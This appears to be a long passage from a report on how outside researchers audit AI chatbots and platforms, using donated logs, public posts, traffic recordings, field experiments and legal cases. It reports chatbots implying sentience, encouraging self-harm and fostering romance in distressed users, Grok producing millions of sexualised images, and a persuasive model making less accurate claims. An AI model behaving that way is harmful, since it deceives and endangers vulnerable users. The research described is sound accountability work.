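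The researchers then gave Gemini a profile of each user, based on their earlier conversations, and asked it to score the answers again. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice on fasting may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder a month ago. Auditors who open a new account and ask an invented question will miss this kind of failure unless they also invent a conversation history.

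The export records which model answered, so researchers can also study models that the company has since withdrawn. In all four countries, the high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This rise does not necessarily mean that the newer models are less safe. Each conversation is scored by its worst answer, so longer conversations have more chances to fail, and people may have asked the newer models harder questions.

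The scores also depend heavily on Gemini's judgement. As a check, one of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country and found a specific fault in all 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but the check did not show how many dangerous answers Gemini missed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as measures of risk because the records do not show whether anyone followed the advice and came to harm.

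### People who say a chatbot harmed them

A general sample of users may contain very few people who have suffered a serious but rare harm, so researchers have to look for them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used public announcements, personal referrals, journalists and a support group called the Human Line Project to find people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The 19 people whose records they could use had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o.

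A language model labelled every message using the researchers' 28 categories. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

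The 69 messages are fairly solid evidence, because two researchers read everything the model had labelled as suicidal and rejected 12 of its 81 labels. The other percentages are less certain, because the model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time on a test sample. The researchers left out records that showed no signs of delusion, so the study cannot measure how common delusions are, even among people who report harm. But it shows that these chatbots behaved this way with real people in distress, which tests with simulated patients cannot establish.

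*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger set of cases in much less detail. It used 185 answers to an online form on the Human Line Project's website, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others, but no conversation logs. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the reports described delusional beliefs. Four reports, all from people other than the user, described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the reports, and Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning that cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Both studies found people through the same support group, so some cases may appear in both.

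### Who donates, and who never agreed

People who hand over years of private conversations may differ from those who refuse. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that of 2,884 ChatGPT users who qualified for a donation study on Prolific, 767 (27%) completed it and donated their history. When researchers asked those 767 for their histories again, 425 sent them.

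The effect on a result can be enormous. Let d be the share of eligible people who donate, and r the share of donors who show some behaviour. Without assumptions about the people who did not donate, the true share among everyone eligible lies between

d × r and d × r + (1 − d)

If 10% of the 767 donors had received dangerous advice, the share among all 2,884 could be anywhere from 2.7% (if none of the others had) to 76% (if all of them had). Neither extreme is likely, but adding more donors of the same kind would not narrow the range.

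The people missing from these studies may be the most important ones for research on harm. Morrin and colleagues found that accounts by relatives and others mentioned a loss of insight 37.9 percentage points more often than users' own accounts did. A person who still believes that a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret is unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot delusions. Children are largely missing too. Karnam and colleagues' youngest donors were 18, so their records can't be used to study how ChatGPT treats the teenagers for whom OpenAI built its teen mode.

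Donated conversations also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of the exchanges in their collection, or about 106,000. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Nigerian donors, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent.

Researchers try to limit the exposure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's website ran a program on the donor's computer that removed names and email addresses before any data left it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which describes the same group of donors, acknowledges that a combination of life events can still identify someone. The researchers therefore keep the conversations unpublished and let other academics apply for a limited part of them under a contract. This protects the donors, but most readers cannot check the labels, just as they cannot check OpenAI's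 scores on its users' conversations.

### Images that Grok posted in public

Researchers don't need data donors when a chatbot publishes its own output. xAI's chatbot Grok, for example, posts images from its X account when users ask for them. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis.

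The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. The group classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Its estimate for all the images assumes that they contained the same proportion:

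12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Each image in the sample stands for about 231 posted images, so the 101 images of children become about 23,000.

The standard formula for a random sample gives the margin of error for the proportion p in a sample of n images:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

That is two-thirds of a percentage point, or about 31,000 images. If chance were the only source of error, the total would very probably be between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images and is less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

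Classification is a much bigger source of uncertainty than sampling. An AI tool sorted the images and people reviewed some of its work, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). If the final count included every sexualised image but also 5% of the harmless ones, the true total would be about 2.92 million, and the error would be nearly three times the sampling margin.

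The definition of a sexualised image matters even more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids visible. The group did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number that violated a real person's consent must be lower.

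Three other studies made estimates. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used two AI models to examine 525,000 of Grok's images and checked some of them by eye. It counted only sexualised images of women and estimated that these made up at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined a separate set of 20,000 images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied conversations from February and March, after X had restricted the feature.

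| Estimate | Images or conversations from | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
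| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image |

The first three figures agree reasonably well after accounting for their different definitions, and together they are strong evidence that Grok produced millions of sexualised images. The drop to 3% reflects both X's restrictions and a much stricter definition, and the data are not enough to separate their effects.

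Fontana and colleagues' study shows how much an AI classifier can overcount. Using ten test accounts, they visited Grok's replies page at random times and gathered about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them. An openly available AI model examined the 50,041 whose images were still online and flagged 2,643, but a person reviewed every flagged case and confirmed only 1,526. Without that review, the published rate would have been 5.3%.

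The other 1,436 conversations had images that the researchers could no longer retrieve. X may have removed some of these images because they were abusive, in which case the 3% figure is too low. If all the missing images were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%. Auditors of public posts can reduce this problem by saving copies as soon as the posts appear.

Public posts also leave out everything that happens in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. People could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app. Someone who watched only X could have concluded that xAI had largely solved the problem.

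### Where chatbots send what users type

When a chatbot's web page shares data with another company, the user's browser sends it, so an auditor can record this traffic without access to the chatbot company's computers. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular chatbots this way. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded what the browser sent until the answer was complete. They then searched the recording for the prompt, the answer, the address of the conversation, and the name and email address on the account. Websites often scramble such details before sending them, so the search also covered dozens of encoded and scrambled versions.

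Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address, or a code that identifies the conversation, to advertising, analytics or social media companies. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors saw on their screens. Genspark also put the whole question into a request to Google Maps. Using the private mode that some chatbots offer substantially reduced the tracking.

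This is strong evidence because the recordings contain the data itself. A recording like Genspark's would disprove a company's promise never to share the text of conversations. A recording that shows no sharing proves much less, because the chatbot company can pass data on from its own servers without involving the browser. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, sends its Clarity data to an address on Copilot's own website, so Jazlan and colleagues did not count it as sharing with an outsider. Gemini contacted no outside companies but sent data to Google's own analytics service. The recordings also cannot show what the recipients did with the information, and one short question in a desktop browser may not trigger all the data transfers that a long conversation or a phone app would.

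### Data centres seen from above

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The images are useful because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or next to the building. An analyst can count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they could remove. Permits for generators or turbines and the company's own announcements provide two more estimates. Images from different dates show when each part of the site was finished.

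The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI estimated that it could supply its computing equipment with 946 megawatts. An analyst could check this estimate by counting the site's cooling units in a photograph. If each unit could remove 4 megawatts of heat, the site would need about 237 of them. But if each could remove only 3 megawatts, 237 units would support just 711 megawatts of computing. An analyst who counts the units correctly can therefore still get the capacity wrong, which is why the permits and announcements matter.

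The number of chips is harder to estimate because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment used 2 kilowatts, 946 megawatts would power 473,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, it would power about 631,000.

Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are doing. The same chips can switch between training a new model and answering customers' questions within a day. The owner may rent some of them to another company, leave some idle, or spread one training run across several sites. Cooling capacity limits how much computing a site can do but does not reveal its purpose. The images could still be useful to the auditors in Brundage and colleagues' higher assurance levels, who compare a company's declared training runs with its hardware. If the images showed a large building missing from the company's declaration, the auditors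 would know to ask about it, but they would need the company's records to find out what it had run there.

### The missing total

To calculate how often a chatbot causes harm, an auditor needs the number of harmful conversations and the total number of conversations. Outsiders could estimate both for Grok's posts on X because the images were public. For private ChatGPT conversations, they can find some harmful cases but have no independent count of the total.

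Morrin and colleagues' reports do not show how common such harm is, because the share of affected people who filled in the form is unknown. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 126 of the reports, and Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly users, which comes from OpenAI. If everyone who suffered such harm had filled in the form, the rate would be about 1 in 7 million. If only one in a thousand had, it would be about 1 in 7,000. The reports are compatible with both rates, and a health authority would respond very differently to each.

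An outsider could try to estimate the total number of ChatGPT conversations from donated histories by multiplying the average number per donor by the number of users. Donors averaged 461 conversations in Karnam and colleagues' study and 162 in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's, so the two totals would differ almost threefold, mainly because the teams recruited different people.

Only the company can count all the conversations and break the count down by model version, country and age. It also has the private images, the records of what its filters blocked, and the logs of what its servers sent to other companies. Approved researchers in the EU have a legal route to some non-public platform data, but for most chatbot conversations, the company currently decides whether to share them. Moore and colleagues recommend that AI companies share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent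 researchers and public health authorities. They want the records to include borderline cases, in which a conversation looked worrying but nobody reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs.

A company that publishes a rate per conversation should also give the number of users affected. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, about one in five health conversations was high-risk, but between 52% and 62% of users in each country had received at least one high-risk answer. Publishing only the rate per conversation would make the problem look much smaller.

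## Experiments on AI's effects run without the company

Even a complete count of conversations would not show that a chatbot had changed anyone, because people choose whether to use an AI system, and those who do may have differed from everyone else before they started. In Denmark, workers who use chatbots with their employers' encouragement earn about 9% more than similar workers who neither use them nor are encouraged to. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found from pay records that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT came out.

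Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the system and Y₀ the same person's outcome without it. A comparison of users with non-users then measures

E[Y₁ | user] − E[Y₀ | non-user] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | user] + (E[Y₀ | user] − E[Y₀ | non-user])

where E is an average. The first term on the right is the system's effect on its users. The term in brackets is the gap that would have existed anyway, which accounts for all of the Danish 9%.

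A randomised experiment makes the term in brackets zero on average, because chance decides who uses the system. Large platforms constantly run such experiments to increase engagement and advertising income, but rarely let academics do so, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes. Outsiders cannot change the system on the company's computers, but they can change what reaches a user's screen, or give a model to some people and not others. When they can do neither, they have to find a fair comparison in existing records.

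### Changing what people see on X

Two experiments have tested how the algorithm that chooses and orders posts on X affects users' politics. The algorithm is an AI system but not a chatbot, so the results are not evidence of how ChatGPT affects people's opinions.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that showed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then sent back a reordered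 feed. The whole process took about three seconds, and the researchers imposed the same delay on the control groups so that it would not reveal the treatment.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, cutting their exposure to such posts by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts. The researchers could not access all of X's posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

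Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. These effects are only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and both intervals nearly reach zero, though Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects with about three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility. The opposite results of the two experiments are more persuasive, because they are what we would expect if hostile posts cause hostility. Short surveys inside the feed also recorded about 5 points less anger in the group that saw fewer hostile posts, but this effect had gone by the final survey.

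The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so people could not take part on their phones. It also carries some legal risk for researchers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

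Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy questions and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. But among the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

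Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, some people began to follow those activists, and they kept following them when the algorithm was off. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in personality.

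Neither switch affected feelings towards the other party. This does not necessarily contradict the browser experiment, because Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to cause hostility, while switching feeds changes everything at once, including the amount of news and entertainment. The browser experiment is therefore better evidence about hostile posts, and the feed experiment about X's product as it was in 2023.

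Working without X made the feed experiment less precise. Most participants could only report for themselves whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they had, always or most of the time. The figure was 89% among the smaller group who installed an extension that recorded their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues compared participants by assigned feed, whether or not they used it. This preserves the randomization but tends to understate the effect on people who complied.

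### Giving people a model to talk to

Experiments with chatbots are easier in one respect, because an API lets researchers connect a model to their own website, write its instructions and randomly assign participants to different versions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how much 19 language models changed the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. In the treatment groups, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The average treatment moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points, and a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

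Because the researchers wrote the instructions, they could also test why the models were persuasive. They randomly assigned eight strategies, and the most persuasive was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this instruction, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

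That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and a smaller share of its claims was accurate. The two were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from OpenAI's later training. Only OpenAI knows what it changed, though an outside experiment could measure the effect on people.

A month after the conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The effect faded more in a study with a longer follow-up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the models were more persuasive in every comparison. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect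 had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Controlling the model also let researchers in the 2026 study test whether the AI's advantage over debaters came from the length and speed of its replies. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. They could not have tested this by observing ordinary chats, because the chatbot's speed would not have varied in the way the test required.

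These experiments measure how well a model can persuade paid participants when instructed to, not how ChatGPT affects the politics of people who ask it for recipes or help with homework. Many people would not spend 15 minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot unless they were paid. A model may also behave differently on a researcher's website than in the company's app, as the comparison of APIs and chat interfaces showed.

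### Developers who would not work without AI

Researchers can avoid some of this artificiality by giving people ordinary commercial tools for their own work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

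The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to finish 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a strong reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown was less certain, since its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and it was measured only among experts working on code they knew well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of AI coding at one company, cites other randomised trials in which developers finished 21% to 56% faster.

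METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) warns that these figures are unreliable and that AI probably saved more time than they show, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

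Some developers refused to take part, and others took part but kept certain tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take ten hours each, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 19%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

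METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Task times were also hard to measure, since developers often started something else while an AI agent worked. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The first result may still be right for the tools of early 2025, but it is not a reliable description of later ones.

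This problem will affect other outside experiments as AI becomes more common, because every such trial needs people who are willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. Assigning tasks would prevent developers from holding back the ones that suit AI best, but the tasks would be less like their real work.

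### Surveys linked to official records

Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey about chatbot use to Denmark's official records of pay, hours and jobs, because no outsider could randomly decide which of a country's workers use chatbots for two years. The survey, in late 2024, covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, teaching and journalism. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers through their official digital mailboxes, and about 25,000 completed the survey.

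This design has an advantage over data donation. The researchers drew the sample from a register of the whole workforce, so they could compare people who answered with those who did not. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part and found that results were similar for people who needed more encouragement.

Because workers and their employers chose whether to use chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard could not simply compare users with non-users. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

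effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

The method compares changes in pay, so if users earned 9% more than non-users before ChatGPT and both groups' pay then rose by 5%, the estimated effect would be zero. It assumes that the two groups' pay would have changed equally without chatbots. Nobody can prove this, but monthly records from before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 show that users' pay was already growing slightly faster, so the main estimates allow for each group's earlier trend. The result was the same when the researchers used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which should depend less on how ambitious a worker is.

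In Denmark, chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or working hours by December 2024, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. There was no detectable effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people, or fewer early-career workers, than other workplaces. Employment of young workers in the occupations studied had declined, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. Studies with data only on which occupations could use AI, and not on which firms do, cannot show whether adopting firms caused such a decline.

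By the end of 2024, chatbot users did move into new occupations more than non-users, and the difference was equal to about 4% of a full-time job. The groups had not differed in this way before ChatGPT. Chatbots may help people take on unfamiliar work, or people who have just changed jobs may find chatbots particularly useful.

The method would miss any effect that chatbots had on users and non-users alike. If chatbots had lowered everyone's pay by 3%, the difference between the groups would be unchanged. Humlum and Vestergaard think this unlikely, because the 11 occupations' share of all pay and hours in the economy stayed at about 20%, and almost no non-users thought that chatbots had affected their earnings. A more serious limit is that the records end in December 2024, before the spread of AI agents that disrupted METR's second trial, so they cannot show what AI is doing to jobs in 2026.

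The study needed help from a national statistics office but nothing from OpenAI or any other AI company. Researchers in countries without linked records of this kind would find the study hard to repeat.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

In the best-known experiments run with a company's cooperation, Meta let academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns, during the 2020 US election. Two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, assembled the academic team. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of an initiative for partnerships between industry and universities had recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta.

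Cooperation gave the researchers access to the ranking system, so they could replace the algorithm's feed with a chronological one, remove reshared posts, or show people less from sources that shared their politics. A company can also make such changes in its phone apps, and its logs show what each person saw, so researchers don't have to rely on participants' memories. Cooperation also makes larger samples possible. Piccardi and colleagues planned for at least 1,100 people to detect effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. Detecting an effect one-tenth that size would take about 100 times as many people, or 110,000, which few outside teams could afford to recruit and pay.

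The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge. Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers were unpaid and had "full operational and intellectual independence".

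Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project from the inside, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But in an interview with Tech Policy Press, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it was not a model for future work. Meta held all the data, gave the academics only certain kinds, and influenced the order of the work. According to Wagner's account in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Meta's staff expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Early headlines about small effects could weaken the case for regulation.

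The academics replied that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Wagner himself found that Meta had mostly kept its promises. This answers the suspicion that Meta rewrote unwelcome findings, but not the complaint that it influenced which questions came first and which data the academics could use to answer them. Some of the academics agreed with Wagner, telling Times Higher Education that the project showed how valuable such data are but that future collaborations should not follow its model.

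A later dispute concerned which version of the algorithm the experiments had tested. Around the election, Meta had introduced temporary "break glass" measures, which changed the ranking to calm political conflict. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, by critics of the collaboration, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned these measures. The random assignment was still valid, so the chronological feed did perform about as well as the algorithm it replaced. But that algorithm was an emergency version, and the usual one might have compared less favourably with the chronological feed. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), an independent reanalysis found that the published research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are.

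Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that, even though their experiment was independent, X could have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without telling anyone. Their recording extension saved the first 100 posts that several hundred participants saw under each setting, so they could at least report what the algorithm was promoting at the time.

The X experiment also changes how the Meta result should be read. Meta's users all already had the algorithm when the academics switched it off. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no effect, but switching it on did. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were very different platforms, so this doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's politics, but the Meta experiment could not have ruled that out. In November 2025 Tucker, who had helped lead the Meta project, co-wrote a commentary in *Science* on the browser experiment.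 *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, his research centre at New York University, describes the usual dependence on platforms as a major problem because platforms rarely agree to take part.

### Long-term use, unreleased features and whole networks

Experiments run without the company are usually short. The browser experiment lasted ten days and the feed experiment seven weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues' long follow-up measured how much of a brief conversation's effect remained many months later, not the effect of talking to a chatbot every day for those months. A chatbot that shifted opinion by a fifth of a point a week would have almost no effect in a ten-day trial, but could shift it by 10 points in a year if the changes added up. Outsiders could run a year-long trial, but they would have to pay participants throughout, and the control group would have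 to avoid chatbots for the whole year.

Outsiders can also test only what the public can use. A company can try a new memory feature or a more flattering model on 1% of its users and cancel the launch if the results are bad. Independent researchers can start only after the release, and the company may have replaced the product by the time they publish. They also depend on the company keeping the settings that make their experiments possible. For example, Gauthier and colleagues could not have run their experiment if X had offered only one feed.

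Effects on a whole network are the hardest to measure from outside. The browser extension changed what 1,256 people read, but not what anyone wrote. If X pushed hostile posts down for everyone, the people who write them would get less attention and might write fewer, so the total effect could be much larger than 2 degrees. A total effect can also be smaller than a trial suggests. Suppose a chatbot helps job applicants write better letters, and a trial finds that it raises their chance of getting a job from 10% to 15%. If every applicant used it, the number of jobs would stay the same, so the average chance might not rise at all.

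A platform can measure such effects by changing its algorithm for everyone in some cities but not others, then comparing the cities. To do the same with a browser extension, researchers would have to persuade most of a city's users to install it.

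## Legal risks of uninvited research and proposed protections

Researchers can install a browser extension, open an account for an invented teenager or scrape a chatbot's public posts without permission, but doing so usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company can then close their accounts, block their software, send a legal threat or sue.

Closing an account is the easiest of these responses, and it doesn't require a judge's approval. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator produced near-copies of existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended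 users get no refund, so their losses soon reach hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on email addresses and credit cards make it hard to open a new account.

A ban also ends any other work that depends on the account. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they therefore studied milder attacks or shared findings only with close contacts. These reports come from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so they leave out anyone who gave it up altogether.

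### Breach of contract

Terms of service are a contract, and they can forbid things that no statute forbids, such as registering with a false age or collecting posts automatically. A company that sues for breach normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss. This is difficult when the breach is a few hundred queries, so the company may try to claim for the damage done by the published findings instead.

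X did this in 2023 when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later counted Grok's sexualised images. The group had scraped posts for reports that criticised X's handling of hate speech and disinformation. X said the reports had driven advertisers away and sought tens of millions of dollars for the lost business. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had said. A company that objects to a publication normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the publication is false. Civil liberties groups had argued in the case that a company should not be able to avoid that burden by suing for breach of contract, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

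X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges sounded sceptical of X at the hearing. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A win for the group would help researchers who have done nothing more to a company than publish an embarrassing report. It would probably not help a researcher whose scraper had overloaded a company's servers, because that company could point to a direct loss.

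A company can also sue in another country. Media Matters, an American watchdog, used a test account in 2023 to show that adverts for major brands could appear beside pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued in several countries, including Ireland. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The judges did not decide whether the test was fair, but Media Matters now has to defend it in Ireland as well.

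The US government has put pressure on the same two organisations. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from Media Matters. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for Media Matters' journalism. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and a permanent US resident. A judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

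### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and lets the computer's owner sue. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, using most of the test accounts described so far could have been a crime.

Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the five designs for auditing platforms, and other academics and journalists challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. By the time the court decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020, the case concerned two computer scientists who wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by creating fake job profiles. Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the Act. MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020) quotes two of his reasons: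 such terms do not give people adequate notice of what is criminal, and private companies would in effect be writing criminal law.

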